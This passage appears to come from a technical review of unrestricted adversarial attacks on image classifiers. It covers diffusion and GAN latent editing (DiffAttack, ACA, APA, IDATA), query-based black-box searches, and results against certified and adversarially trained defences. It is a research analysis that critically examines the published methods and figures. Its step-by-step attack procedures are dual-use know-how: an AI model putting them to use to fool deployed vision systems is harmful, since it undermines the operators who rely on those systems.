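
Stable Diffusion can draw almost any subject, and inverting it does not require a separate inverter network. An encoder first compresses the photograph, and the diffusion model works on this compressed version. With σ_t at zero, the DDIM sampler is deterministic, so an attacker can run its steps in reverse. In the notation used earlier, a denoising step is

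x_{t−1} = α_{t−1}·x̂₀ + β_{t−1}·n̂(x_t)

where x̂₀ is the predicted clean image and n̂(x_t) is the estimated noise. Recovering x_t from x_{t−1} exactly would require the noise estimate at x_t, which is the unknown. DDIM inversion uses the estimate at x_{t−1} instead, on the assumption, which *DIA* (2025) sets out, that neighbouring estimates are nearly equal.

A one-dimensional example shows how the error builds up. Suppose again that an image is a single number from a standard normal distribution. The best estimate of the noise in x_t is then β_t·x_t. Because α_t² + β_t² = 1, we can write α_t = cos θ_t and β_t = sin θ_t, where θ_t rises from 0° for a clean image to 90° for pure noise. A denoising step then multiplies x_t by

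α_{t−1}·α_t + β_{t−1}·β_t = cos(θ_t − θ_{t−1})

Inversion should divide by this cosine, but the approximation multiplies by it again. With 20 equal steps of 4.5°, inverting five steps and then denoising them shrinks the number by 3%, and going all the way to noise and back shrinks it by 12%. With 200 steps, the full round trip shrinks it by only 1.2%.

Classifier-free guidance adds another error if the attack uses it when denoising but not when inverting, because the two processes then use different noise estimates. A common fix is to adjust the model's embedding of the empty prompt until guided denoising reproduces the original photograph.

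### Two attacks from 2023

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, describe DiffAttack. It uses 20 sampling steps but inverts the photograph through only five of them, so most of the picture is still present in the latent vector. The attack then adjusts this vector for 30 rounds. In each round, it denoises the vector, decodes the image, and updates the vector to lower a weighted sum of three losses:

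- The attack loss is the negative of the classifier's cross-entropy, so lowering it reduces the classifier's confidence in the true class.
- The transfer loss is the variance of the cross-attention map, which records how strongly each part of the picture responds to the prompt, here the name of the true class. Lowering the variance spreads the attention evenly, so the diffusion model no longer picks out the object.
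- The structure loss is the squared difference between the self-attention maps of the edited and unedited versions. These maps record which parts of a picture resemble one another, and keeping them similar preserves the layout.

The attack leaves the early denoising steps unchanged because they determine the image's layout, while the later steps fill in detail. It also uses the empty-prompt remedy to reconstruct the photograph accurately.

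ACA, introduced in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), inverts the photograph all the way to noise and changes the latent vector there. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes the method as projected gradient descent constrained to the images that the diffusion model can produce. Each update raises the classifier's loss, then limits the total change to a fixed budget in latent space. To save computation, ACA uses a skip gradient, which treats the whole denoising chain as a constant multiplier when passing the classifier's gradient back to the latent vector. The latent budget and the diffusion model's tendency to produce natural images preserve the photograph's content.

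### How researchers measure transfer

Both attacks target classifiers whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Researchers usually make the images with white-box access to one classifier, the surrogate, and then test the same images on other classifiers, the targets. Chen, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs from a 2017 competition and eleven classifiers. Five were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters; four were transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another; and two were Mixers, which combine patches in a simpler way.

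The table gives the average share of edited images that the other ten classifiers got wrong. An answer counts as wrong if it differs from the photograph's original label, and no person checked the edited images. The error rates include photographs that the classifiers got wrong before any attack, 10.6% on average. Each row compares DiffAttack with the best of five pixel attacks, all variants of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

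| Surrogate | Best pixel attack | Its error rate | Its FID | DiffAttack error rate | DiffAttack FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | S²I-FGSM | 59.1% | 79.8 | 60.8% | 62.6 |
| VGG-19 | S²I-FGSM | 51.0% | 82.9 | 61.8% | 63.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | MI-FGSM | 50.1% | 76.4 | 59.5% | 62.9 |
| Inception-v3 | PI-FGSM | 41.6% | 92.5 | 34.6% | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt | S²I-FGSM | 79.5% | 99.4 | 77.8% | 73.3 |
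| Swin-B | PI-FGSM | 59.4% | 89.7 | 61.2% | 65.5 |

DiffAttack transferred much better from VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2, slightly better from ResNet-50 and Swin-B, and worse from the other two. Its advantage in image quality was more consistent. The unedited photographs had an FID of 57.8, and in every row DiffAttack's FID was closer to this than the pixel attacks' FIDs were.

The averages don't show that the better attack depended on the type of target. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the pixel attack S²I-FGSM did better against VGG-19, which is also a convolutional network, fooling it 90.8% of the time compared with 75.6% for DiffAttack. DiffAttack did better against the transformer ViT-B, with a rate of 51.2% compared with 36.1% for S²I-FGSM.

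Collins and colleagues measured a lower transfer rate for DiffAttack, but two of their eight targets were adversarially trained. DiffAttack also caused error rates of 86.1% to 98.2% on its own surrogate, compared with almost 100% for pixel attacks. When Chen, Chen and colleagues tried to make models give one particular wrong answer, every attack they tested had a low transfer rate.

Chen, Li and colleagues report that ACA beat earlier attacks by an average of 13.3–50.4% on normally trained classifiers. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later found a smaller advantage over the best pixel attack in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. Averaged over surrogates and targets, the error rate was 61.4% for ACA, 60.6% for DiffAttack and 58.1% for S²I-FGSM.

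### Why latent edits might transfer better

Chen, Chen and colleagues argue that pixel attacks produce fine noise that exploits quirks of the surrogate, while latent edits change broader patterns related to the picture's content. They also compare denoising to purification, reasoning that any change that reaches the final image has already survived several denoising steps and so should be less fragile. Finally, they argue that because a diffusion model can itself recognise objects, confusing its attention resembles fooling a second surrogate.

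The paper's own experiments show only a small benefit from the transfer loss. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average error rate was 30.0% without the prompt or the transfer loss. Adding the prompt raised it to 33.5%, and adding the transfer loss as well raised it to 34.6%.

Changing broader patterns doesn't guarantee transfer either. Chen, Chen and colleagues tried altering the prompt's embedding instead of the image's latent vector, as SD-NAE later did for generated images. The results looked more realistic and fooled the Inception-v3 surrogate about as often, but ResNet-50 misclassified only 20.4% of them, compared with 40.5% for latent edits. Chen and colleagues suggest that text gives too little control over local areas of the image. Attacks that change only colours, which also have no pixel budget, transferred worse than the best pixel attacks.

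*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) drops the denoising steps and adjusts the compressed image that Stable Diffusion's decoder expands into pixels. It reports better transfer than pixel attacks and attributes this to the decoder, which tends to produce low-frequency changes (ones that vary gradually across the picture). If this is right, an attacker may be able to get much of the benefit without the diffusion steps. But the attack also averages its gradients over transformed copies of each image, which improved transfer in Collins and colleagues' tests, so the decoder may not account for all of the improvement.

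### Preference alignment

An edited image should look like the original photograph and fool the classifier, but these goals conflict. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats them as two preferences, an idea borrowed from work that trains diffusion models on human ratings. Its method, APA, optimises them in separate stages because optimising them together is unstable. The first stage fine-tunes a small set of added weights so that the diffusion model reproduces the photograph closely. The second changes the latent vector or the prompt embedding to fool a surrogate classifier.

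Chen, Cheng and colleagues compared two versions of APA with older attacks on the same 1,000 photographs and eleven classifiers. For each target, they averaged the results over all the other surrogates.

| Attack | Average error rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 57.8 |
| PI-FGSM | 55.7% | 94.0 |
| S²I-FGSM | 58.1% | 77.2 |
| DiffAttack | 60.6% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 61.4% | 64.8 |
| APA-SG | 72.0% | 65.2 |
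| APA-GC | 82.3% | 72.0 |

APA-SG gained more than ten points over ACA with almost the same FID, which is good evidence that separating the stages helps. APA-GC gained another ten points, but its images had the worst FID of the tested attacks without a pixel budget. Chen, Cheng and colleagues were comparing these attacks with their own, which queries the target directly, so they had no incentive to favor APA.

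### IDATA and the cost of longer chains

To compute how a latent vector affects the final image, an attack normally stores the intermediate state at every denoising step. Memory use therefore grows with the number of steps, which is one reason why earlier attacks edited only a few of them. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, remove this limit by keeping two copies of the latent vector, x and y, and updating each with a noise estimate computed from the other:

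u = a·x + b·n̂(y)

v = a·y + b·n̂(u)

Here a and b are fixed for each step. Given u and v, the program can recover y = (v − b·n̂(u))/a and then x = (u − b·n̂(y))/a. Each noise estimate uses a value that the program already has, so the calculation is exact, unlike DDIM inversion. The program can recompute earlier states instead of storing them. After each update, it blends the two copies slightly to keep them close.

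IDATA inverts 20 of 50 steps and adjusts the latent vector for 20 rounds. The invertible steps cut peak graphics memory from 37.9 GB to 13.1 GB and barely changed the average transfer rate, which went from 67.1% to 67.3%. Chen, Chen and colleagues used a graphics card with 24 GB, too little for the original version.

IDATA saves memory but needs more computation. With two noise estimates per step, its 20 rounds of 20 steps need 800 estimates, compared with about 300 for DiffAttack's 30 rounds of five steps. These totals exclude the backward pass, in which IDATA recomputes its intermediate states. Pan and colleagues give no running times.

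IDATA also restricts the edit to low frequencies. It splits the latent vector into coarse and fine components with a wavelet transform and changes only the coarse one, so the four values in each two-by-two block change together. In Pan and colleagues' ablation, this restriction lowered the transfer rate from 67.1% to 64.4%, although they argue that it improves transfer because different classifiers rely on the same broad structures. Its benefit was less visible change, with LPIPS falling from 0.162 to 0.143.

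The next table gives the average error rates of the other ten classifiers in Pan and colleagues' main comparison. Their published averages for Inception-v3 include the surrogate, which raises them by about five points, so the table's figures are recalculated without it.

| Surrogate | PI-FGSM | DiffAttack | ACA | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.7% | 60.9% | 60.5% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.6% | 34.6% | 36.7% | 37.6% |
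| Swin-B | 55.1% | 61.2% | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixer-B | 25.4% | 53.1% | 55.2% | 56.6% |

IDATA beat ACA by about one or two points in each row, with much smaller visible changes. But the comparison leaves out APA and S²I-FGSM, which was the strongest pixel attack from three of the six surrogates in the DiffAttack study. APA beat ACA by a much larger margin in Chen, Cheng and colleagues' tests than IDATA did here, so IDATA's main advance is probably lower memory use rather than better transfer.

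### Where the edits go wrong

Even with enough memory, image quality limits how deeply an attacker can invert. A noisier latent vector gives the attack more room to fool the classifier, but it holds less of the original photograph. When Chen, Chen and colleagues inverted ten steps instead of five, without their other safeguards, the FID was 97.9 rather than 66.7, and the pictures were visibly distorted. Pan and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because, at 24, their edits exceeded their LPIPS limit of 0.14.

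*SCA* (2024) tries to limit this drift with DDPM inversion, which records the random noise used at each sampling step as well as the starting point. It then adjusts the latent vector using guidance about what the picture should show. Better inversion only ensures that the unedited photograph is reconstructed accurately, and the attack can still change its content afterwards.

Optimising for transfer can make this worse. Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that it can introduce visual features of the wrong class, as happened when Zhao and colleagues' search put a tower in a photograph of a church. A picture that has really changed class would fool every target model, and the protocol would record this as excellent transfer.

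A latent budget does not guarantee a small change in pixels. If an attack changes x_t by δ and the noise estimate stays the same, the predicted clean image changes by δ/α_t. A change of 0.1 becomes about 0.11 when α_t is 0.9, but 1 when α_t is 0.1. In practice the noise estimate changes too, and later steps may shrink or enlarge the difference before the decoder turns it into pixels. Fazlija and colleagues therefore count attacks with latent budgets as unrestricted.

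In Pan and colleagues' tests, ACA had an LPIPS of 0.378 to 0.390 despite its latent budget. DiffAttack, which has no such budget but inverts fewer steps and preserves the self-attention maps, had an LPIPS of 0.130 to 0.139. FID compares whole sets of images, so it is a less reliable guide to how well an edit preserves its source. ACA's FID was 64.8 in one comparison and 76.6 to 85.3 in the other, though both used the same photographs. Human raters noticed the edits made by all three diffusion-based attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested.

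## Attacking a classifier through its outputs alone

A black-box attacker who doesn't want to rely on transfer can query the target by submitting images and using the answers. A score-based attack uses the classifier's confidence in each class, and a decision-based attack uses only its top label. Queries can cost money. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* gives a price of $0.001 per query at Clarifai, an image-recognition company, so an attack that needs 20,000 queries would cost $20 per image.

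### Why a smaller search space helps

A score-based attacker can estimate the gradient by trial. A common method nudges the input x by a small amount η in q random directions u₁ to u_q and records how the score S changes:

estimated gradient = (1/q) · Σₖ uₖ · [S(x + η·uₖ) − S(x)] / η

Directions that raise the score a lot get a large weight in the average. If the score is close to a straight line and the input has d numbers, a step along this estimate gains about √(q / (q + d)) of what an equally long step along the true gradient would gain. With 30 random directions:

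- A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and the step gains 1.4%.
- Stable Diffusion's compressed version has 3,136 numbers, and the step gains 10%.
- A GAN latent vector of 100 numbers gives 48%.

Most latent guesses also still look like pictures, so an attacker who runs out of queries has something to use.

The drawback is that a small space may contain no image that is both close to the photograph and misclassified. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* argues that latent searches often stall for this reason and waste tens of thousands of queries. Its own attack adds the difference between two decoded images to the original photograph x₀:

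x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀)

where G is the decoder and z₀ is the photograph's latent vector. When z equals z₀ the result is exactly the photograph, so most of the decoder's reconstruction error cancels. The paper also claims that this expands the search from k dimensions to as many as 2k. But 2k is an upper limit, and reaching it requires both latent vectors to vary. For any one photograph z₀ is fixed, which leaves k numbers to search.

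### Using only the label

Latent-HSJA, the attack in the 2022 GAN paper, needs only the classifier's top label. It starts from two photographs of faces, the source and the target. The final image should resemble the source, but the classifier should identify it as the person in the target.

1. Encode both photographs as StyleGAN2 latent vectors of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers.
2. Start at the target's vector, which already gets the wanted label, and move towards the source until the label is about to change.
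3. Try small random changes at that boundary. Add up the ones that keep the wanted label and subtract the ones that lose it, which gives a rough direction away from the boundary.
4. Step in that direction, move towards the source again, and repeat.

The attack starts from a photograph of the target and keeps the wanted label throughout, so its success rate is always 100%. The useful measure is how close the result gets to the source. The table gives this as the LPIPS distance for Latent-HSJA and for the same search on pixels, averaged over attacks on a ResNet-18 that recognises 307 people.

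| Queries | Latent search | Pixel search |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
| 5,000 | 0.061 | 0.132 |
| 20,000 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

The latent search does much better with few queries, but the pixel search overtakes it by 20,000 queries. The comparison slightly favours the latent search, because its distance is measured from the GAN's reconstruction of the source photograph and so leaves out the error of inverting the photograph. Against Clarifai's celebrity recogniser, which covers over 10,000 people, five attacks of about 20,000 queries ended at an average distance of 0.125. According to the paper, a short latent distance sometimes still gives an unusable image.

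### Evolving latent vectors

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, don't estimate a gradient at all. They breed latent vectors for two GANs that accept a class label, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 objects:

1. Draw a population of random latent vectors, 50 for digits and 100 for objects.
2. Generate a picture of the requested class from each vector, query the classifier, and compute a fitness score.
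3. Pick three vectors at random and keep the fittest as a parent.
4. Swap a stretch of numbers between two parents, and sometimes add random noise to the offspring.
5. Repeat for 400 generations.

They compared two fitness functions. Write p₁ and p₂ for the classifier's highest and second-highest confidence, and p_k for its confidence in the requested class k:

- f₁ = 1 − p₁
- f₂ = 1 − (p₁ − p₂) + (1 − p_k)

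The first rewards only uncertainty, so a picture that the classifier gets wrong with 99% confidence scores 0.01, the same as one that it gets right with 99% confidence. The second does penalise the correct answer, but it still scores uncertainty higher than a confident mistake. A 99% confident error scores about 1.02, while an even split between the requested class and another scores 1.5. This matters because a picture that leaves a classifier uncertain may be unclear to people too.

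Nesmachnow and Toutouh required the attack pictures to have high visual quality, to be ones people could classify correctly, and to be varied. Neither fitness function measures any of these, so quality and correct labels depend on the GAN. The fitness functions also lack a term like the one Song and colleagues used in their gradient search to keep the latent vector near its starting point. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that all the generated pictures met the first two requirements, but they describe no labelling procedure, and the searches produced 1.5 million digits and about 4 million objects with each fitness function.

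With f₂, the classifier mislabelled 35% of the digits and 75% of the objects, compared with 24% and 58% with f₁. These are shares of all the pictures generated during the search, including the early generations, so they aren't the chance that an attack succeeds. The rate for digits also varied widely, from 72% of the 3s to 1% of the 9s.

A simpler local search with the same number of evaluations reached about 27% on digits and 55% on objects, so breeding vectors helped. The results lack a comparison with ordinary pictures from the same GANs, which would show how many of the errors came from the generator producing the wrong thing. The classifier's confidence gives a hint. Under f₁, it was more than 50% confident in its wrong answer for only 27% of the misclassified airplanes, compared with 74% under f₂.

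### Searching a diffusion model's latent vector and condition

Chen, Cheng and colleagues query the target classifier while Stable Diffusion edits a photograph. They invert the photograph through the last five of 20 sampling steps. Before the first denoising step and after each of the five, they use up to Q queries to work out how to change the latent vector, for a maximum of 6Q. Each of these six rounds can change any number in the latent vector by at most 0.1.

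They tried six existing query methods inside this loop. The best, ZOsignSGD, uses the gradient estimate above with 30 directions, then moves every number up or down by a fixed amount. With 360 queries, it fooled the eleven classifiers 78.7% of the time on average. The weakest, SimBA, changes one number at a time and reached 20.4%, only about 10 points above the 10.6% error rate on unedited photographs.

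The second thing to attack is the condition, meaning the embedding of the prompt, which here names the photograph's class. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tried two changes:

- **Second-choice guidance** uses one query per step to find the classifier's most likely wrong class, then adds guidance towards that class.
- **Condition search** tries 60 small random changes to the prompt embedding at each step, scores the predicted clean image from each, and shifts the embedding in the direction that most helps the attack.

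The table gives results for ZOsignSGD on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. APA-GC was the strongest transfer attack in the comparison.

| Attack | Queries per image | Average error rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.6% | 57.8 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 82.3% | 72.0 |
| Latent search | 360 | 78.7% | 59.4 |
| With second-choice guidance, strength 1.5 | 365 | 85.4% | 62.8 |
| With condition search | 665 | 84.6% | 60.1 |
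| Latent search, double budget | 720 | 87.9% | 59.6 |
| Double budget, second-choice guidance, strength 2.5 | 725 | 93.9% | 67.4 |

The latent search contributes most to the error rate. In a separate test on ResNet-50, it caused a 79.2% error rate by itself, against 32.1% for condition search alone and 14.8% for second-choice guidance alone. Using a similar number of queries on the latent vector instead of on condition search also gave a higher error rate, 87.9% against 84.6%. This is probably in part because condition search has a larger space to cover. A Stable Diffusion 2 prompt embedding has 77 × 1,024 = 78,848 numbers, about 25 times as many as the latent vector. Condition search was the better use of queries for the weaker query methods. SimBA's error rate was 45.0% with condition search but only 29.2% with a doubled latent budget.

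A toy version of the attack, on points in a plane drawn from three overlapping clusters, gave a different ranking. Latent search fooled the classifier in 10% of runs, condition search in 49% and second-choice guidance in all of them. The rates differed because each denoising step pulled the point back towards its own cluster. This pull was evidently much weaker on photographs.

Second-choice guidance takes little computation, but Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that it can introduce features of the wrong class, so the 93.9% could include pictures that have partly changed class. Condition search is less likely to do this because it stays close to the original prompt.

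### Searching for an instruction

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search for a sentence instead of a vector. Their attack gives written instructions to FLUX.2, an image editor that follows text, and allows at most 100 queries per photograph:

1. Gemma 4 E4B, a language model that can also read images, looks at the photograph and proposes three edits: one to the background, one to the weather, and one to the object's material or colour.
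2. FLUX.2 makes each edit, and the classifier scores the results. The attack score is the highest confidence in any wrong class minus the confidence in the true class.
3. The search joins the best instruction to the others with "and", one at a time, and keeps each addition that raises the score.
4. Gemma sees which instructions won and lost, and proposes more specific versions of the winner.

The search ends when the classifier mislabels the picture and Gemma rates the edit as plausible and the main object as intact.

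Against six normally trained classifiers, the success rate ranged from 77.9% on MambaVision to 94.1% on ResNet-50. The strongest of four earlier query attacks, MCGAttack, reached 82.6% on ResNet-50 but between 20.9% and 49.4% on the other five. But most of the earlier attacks had to limit how much they changed the pixels, which is harder than changing the weather in an image.

Successful attacks took 9 to 14 queries on average. If failed attacks were included and each used all 100 queries, the average for MambaVision would rise from 14.5 to about 33.

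Song, Go and Jung then reused the instructions on 50 new photographs from each of 430 classes. Instructions found by attacking Swin-B, a transformer, caused an average error rate of 43.4% across eleven classifiers. They take this as evidence of reusable weaknesses to particular natural changes. But this rate includes photographs that the classifiers would have misclassified unedited, and instructions from a version of the attack without the structured search reached 31.1%. The Swin-B instructions also caused more errors in ResNet-50 than in Swin-B itself, 49.5% against 36.7%. The instructions seem to make photographs harder for classifiers in general, rather than exploit something particular to Swin-B.

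### Query budgets

The success rates below can't be ranked against one another, because the datasets and the definitions of success differ.

| Attack | Classifier returns | Queries | Images | Reported success | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-HSJA | Label | Up to 20,000 per image | Faces | 100% | True by construction |
| Nesmachnow and Toutouh | Scores | About 5,000 per run (digits), 13,300 (objects) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 35%, 75% | Share of all pictures generated |
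| Chen, Cheng and colleagues, latent search | Scores | Up to 360 or 720 per image | 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs | 78.7%, 87.9% | Any answer but the original label |
| Song, Go and Jung | Scores | Up to 100 per image | 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs | 77.9–94.1% | Wrong answer on an edit that Gemma accepts |

The figures for Nesmachnow and Toutouh are the number of pictures they report divided by the number of runs. Their population sizes and numbers of generations suggest higher figures, up to 20,000 and 40,000.

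### Where these attacks fail

None of the four studies reports having people label the images that fooled the classifier. The nearest substitute is Gemma's check that the result is plausible, but Gemma is given the requested edit, so this is an easier test than naming the object without hints. Recolouring is a particular risk because some ImageNet classes differ mainly in colour, and a bird recoloured with another species' plumage may need a new label. Song, Go and Jung guarded against one version of this problem. Between 0.9% and 6.5% of their instructions named another ImageNet class, and they counted the attack as failed if the classifier predicted that class.

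Unchecked labels matter more when the classifier is good. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a human study by Riccio and Tonella, who found that generated inputs that cause errors are more likely to be invalid when the system under test is high-quality. A better classifier makes fewer errors on valid inputs, so invalid ones can make up a larger share of the total. Suppose that 2% of a generator's pictures are unrecognisable and that every one of them counts as an error. If the classifier gets 10% of the recognisable pictures wrong, about 17% of its recorded errors are unrecognisable pictures. If it gets only 1% wrong, about 67% are. A search for errors is likely to find these unrecognisable pictures too.

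Software that checks whether a picture resembles the training data does not show whether the picture still belongs to its original class, because a 7 that has turned into a clear 1 would pass. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) instead recruited 364 people and had two of them judge each misclassified picture by choosing a class or marking the picture as invalid.

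A small query budget also weakens the attacks. On ResNet-50 and ViT-B, Chen, Cheng and colleagues' latent search reached an average error rate of 46.1% with 180 queries and 92.6% with 1,440. But extra queries can hurt a label-only attack. When the same team ran Latent-HSJA on diffusion latents, its error rate on ResNet-50 fell from 62.1% with 360 queries to 54.8% with 7,200. The longer search moved the images closer to the original photographs and left them right on the classifier's boundary, where rounding the pixels to whole brightness steps often restored the correct label.

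## Results against adversarially trained and certified classifiers

The strongest defences of 2018 protected classifiers against small pixel changes. To test whether these defences would also stop images made from scratch, Song and colleagues ran their GAN search against two certified classifiers and three adversarially trained ones. Crowd workers labelled every image, a check that most later tests on defended classifiers skip, but the success rates are still easy to misread.

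### Certified classifiers

Both certified classifiers, one built by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues and the other by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, classify MNIST digits. For each classifier, Song and colleagues generated 10,000 misclassified images, 1,000 per digit, without adding pixel noise. Any wrong label counted as a success. The majority vote of five crowd workers then determined each image's true label.

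| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Highest possible error rate under pixel changes up to 0.1 | Attack images that people gave the intended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 5.8% | 88.8% |

The last two columns are shares of different things. The certified figure is a share of a fixed set of digits. Kolter and Wong's proof covers 94.2% of the test digits, so changes of up to 0.1 can make the classifier wrong on at most 5.8% of them. That includes the 1.8% it gets wrong without any change. (The paper's text describes this as a test-set figure, though a table caption refers to the training set.)

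The search keeps only images that fool the classifier. The 88.8% attack figure is the share of those images that people agreed showed the intended digit, confirming that the classifier was wrong. It is not the classifier's error rate on all generated digits.

The attack's success rate is the share of images that people confirm, so it doesn't reflect how many tries the search needed. A search could fool classifier A on every second try and classifier B on one try in fifty, and still collect 1,000 images against each. If people confirm 88% of both sets, the two classifiers get the same score, although B took 25 times as many tries to fool. Song and colleagues don't report how many tries their searches took. The error caps of their two classifiers differ sixfold, but the attack's success rates differ by only two points.

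People confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images meant to be 1s, compared with 81% to 97% for the other digits. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so a small addition may turn it into something else.

Pixel attacks can also fool these classifiers if they have a larger budget. Song and colleagues raised the budget of PGD until it succeeded about as often as their search. Against Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier, PGD needed a budget of 0.31 and succeeded 86.0% of the time. Against Kolter and Wong's, it needed 0.2, twice the certified budget, and succeeded 83.5% of the time. However, people picked out the digits altered by PGD more easily than the generated ones.

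### Why the certificates still hold

An image that fools a certified classifier seems to disprove its certificate, but it doesn't:

1. Take a test image x of a 7 that the classifier gets right. A certificate with a budget of 0.1 proves that the classifier also answers "7" for every image that differs from x by at most 0.1 at every pixel.
2. Take a generated image g that people call a 7 and the classifier calls a 1.
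3. If g were within 0.1 of x at every pixel, the classifier would have answered "7". It answered "1", so g differs from x by more than 0.1 at some pixel.
4. The same reasoning applies to every other certified 7, so g lies outside all of their neighbourhoods, and none of the proofs covers it.

This conclusion doesn't require measuring any distances, and an image can easily fall outside the neighbourhoods. Moving a 7 one pixel to the left turns some pixels at the edge of the stroke from black to white, a change of up to 1, which is ten times the budget. People would still read the digit as a 7.

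Certifying g itself would not help, because the proof would only guarantee that nearby images get the same wrong answer.

One of the conference's reviewers called the results on defended classifiers "somewhat misleading", because the developers of those defences had assumed a different attacker. The reviewer asked Song and colleagues to state more clearly that the evaluation was not fair to these defences, and suggested training on the generated images as a more natural defence. The published paper notes that the results don't mean the certified defence is broken. Its adversarial training experiments use only PGD, so they don't test the defence the reviewer suggested.

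### Adversarially trained classifiers

To test adversarially trained classifiers, Song and colleagues used an MNIST network from Aleksander Madry and colleagues and trained their own classifiers for SVHN house numbers and CelebA faces. This time, the attacker had to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer. They made 100 images for each pair of true class and wrong class, which gives 9,000 images for each digit dataset and 200 for CelebA, which has two classes. Five workers again voted on each image.

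| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | PGD success | Search without noise | Search with noise | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry network, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 0.3 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% | 0.03 |
| ResNet, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 0.03 |

Song and colleagues warn that the PGD figures are not directly comparable with their own, because PGD could aim for any wrong answer and make only small changes. The rates also measure different things, since PGD's is the share of test images on which the attack worked, while the search's is the share of successful attack images that people confirmed.

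Two of the rows are weak evidence for other reasons. The SVHN classifier misclassified 59.9% of the images that PGD attacked, so its adversarial training hadn't worked well even against pixel attacks. For CelebA, the drop from 91.1% to 86.7% when the search could add noise is about nine images out of 200, which could easily be chance.

The generator also had more training data than the classifiers, since only it trained on the test images and on SVHN's large extra set. For SVHN, the generator trained on 630,420 images and the classifier on 73,257, so some of the classifier's mistakes may be on styles of house number that were rare in its training data. On MNIST the difference is smaller, at 70,000 images against 60,000. Training on test digits doesn't help an attacker get past a certificate, since a classifier that is certified on a test digit will also classify a close copy of it correctly.

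The success rates also depend on the voting rule. All five workers agreed on the label for only about half of the images, with some variation between datasets. Brown and colleagues' contest required its judges to be unanimous, and under that rule the rates of 84% to 91% would fall to about half. Part of that fall would come from careless clicks, because one worker's mistake is enough to break unanimity.

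### Transfer between defended classifiers

Song and colleagues also tested five other classifiers on the images they had made against the Madry network, keeping only those whose labels people had confirmed. That left roughly 7,700 images without noise and a similar number with it. This is the most informative of their experiments, because people had checked the labels and the images were not selected to fool the classifiers under test. The figures are ordinary accuracies.

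| Classifier | Defence | Ordinary digits | Generated images | Generated images with noise up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry architecture | None | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet | None | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet | Adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Certified | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong | Certified | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

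Song and colleagues highlight the largest fall in accuracy, from 98.2% to 63.0%, in their introduction. That result includes noise of up to 0.3, three times the certified budget. Without the noise, the same classifier scored 84.3%, so the generated shapes account for about 14 points of the fall and the noise for about 21.

Adversarial training raised the ResNet's accuracy by 11 points on the noisy images, which resembled its training examples, but by only one point on the others.

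On images without noise, both certified classifiers did worse than both undefended ones. The certified networks may just be weaker classifiers. Raghunathan and colleagues' network got 4.2% of ordinary digits wrong, about six times as many as the undefended ResNet. Another possible reason is that the attack targeted an adversarially trained network, and classifiers that resist pixel changes may share some of its mistakes. However, the adversarially trained ResNet did slightly better than the undefended one, which is evidence against this explanation.

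### Diffusion attacks on ImageNet classifiers

Later studies moved to ImageNet and replaced the GAN with diffusion models, but they mostly dropped the human labels. Dai and colleagues ran AdvDiff with full access to adversarially trained classifiers. It fooled a ResNet-50 in 92.4% of attempts and a WideResNet-50-2 in 90.6%. AutoAttack's success rates were 56.2% and 55.4% with perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the usual limit for ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the success rate on ResNet-50 by about 7 points for AdvDiff, from 99.8%, and by 39 points for AutoAttack.

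On MNIST, Dai and colleagues' AdvDiff fooled two adversarially trained classifiers 88.6% and 86.5% of the time, compared with 25.6% and 20.8% for PGD. They warn that success rates can include pictures that have turned into the wrong class. In their study of digits, people flagged about a tenth of AdvDiff's pictures for this reason. If that share applies here, the 88.6% success rate would fall to about 80%.

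Generated ImageNet pictures are also often misclassified without any attack, as *VENOM* (2025) documents. The paper describes an attack that guides Stable Diffusion towards a wrong class and switches the guidance off whenever the picture already fools the classifier. Before testing it, the researchers dropped class names that Stable Diffusion tends to misread, such as "drake". This left 466 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and they generated five pictures for each. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 72% of the unattacked pictures after this filtering and 40% without it.

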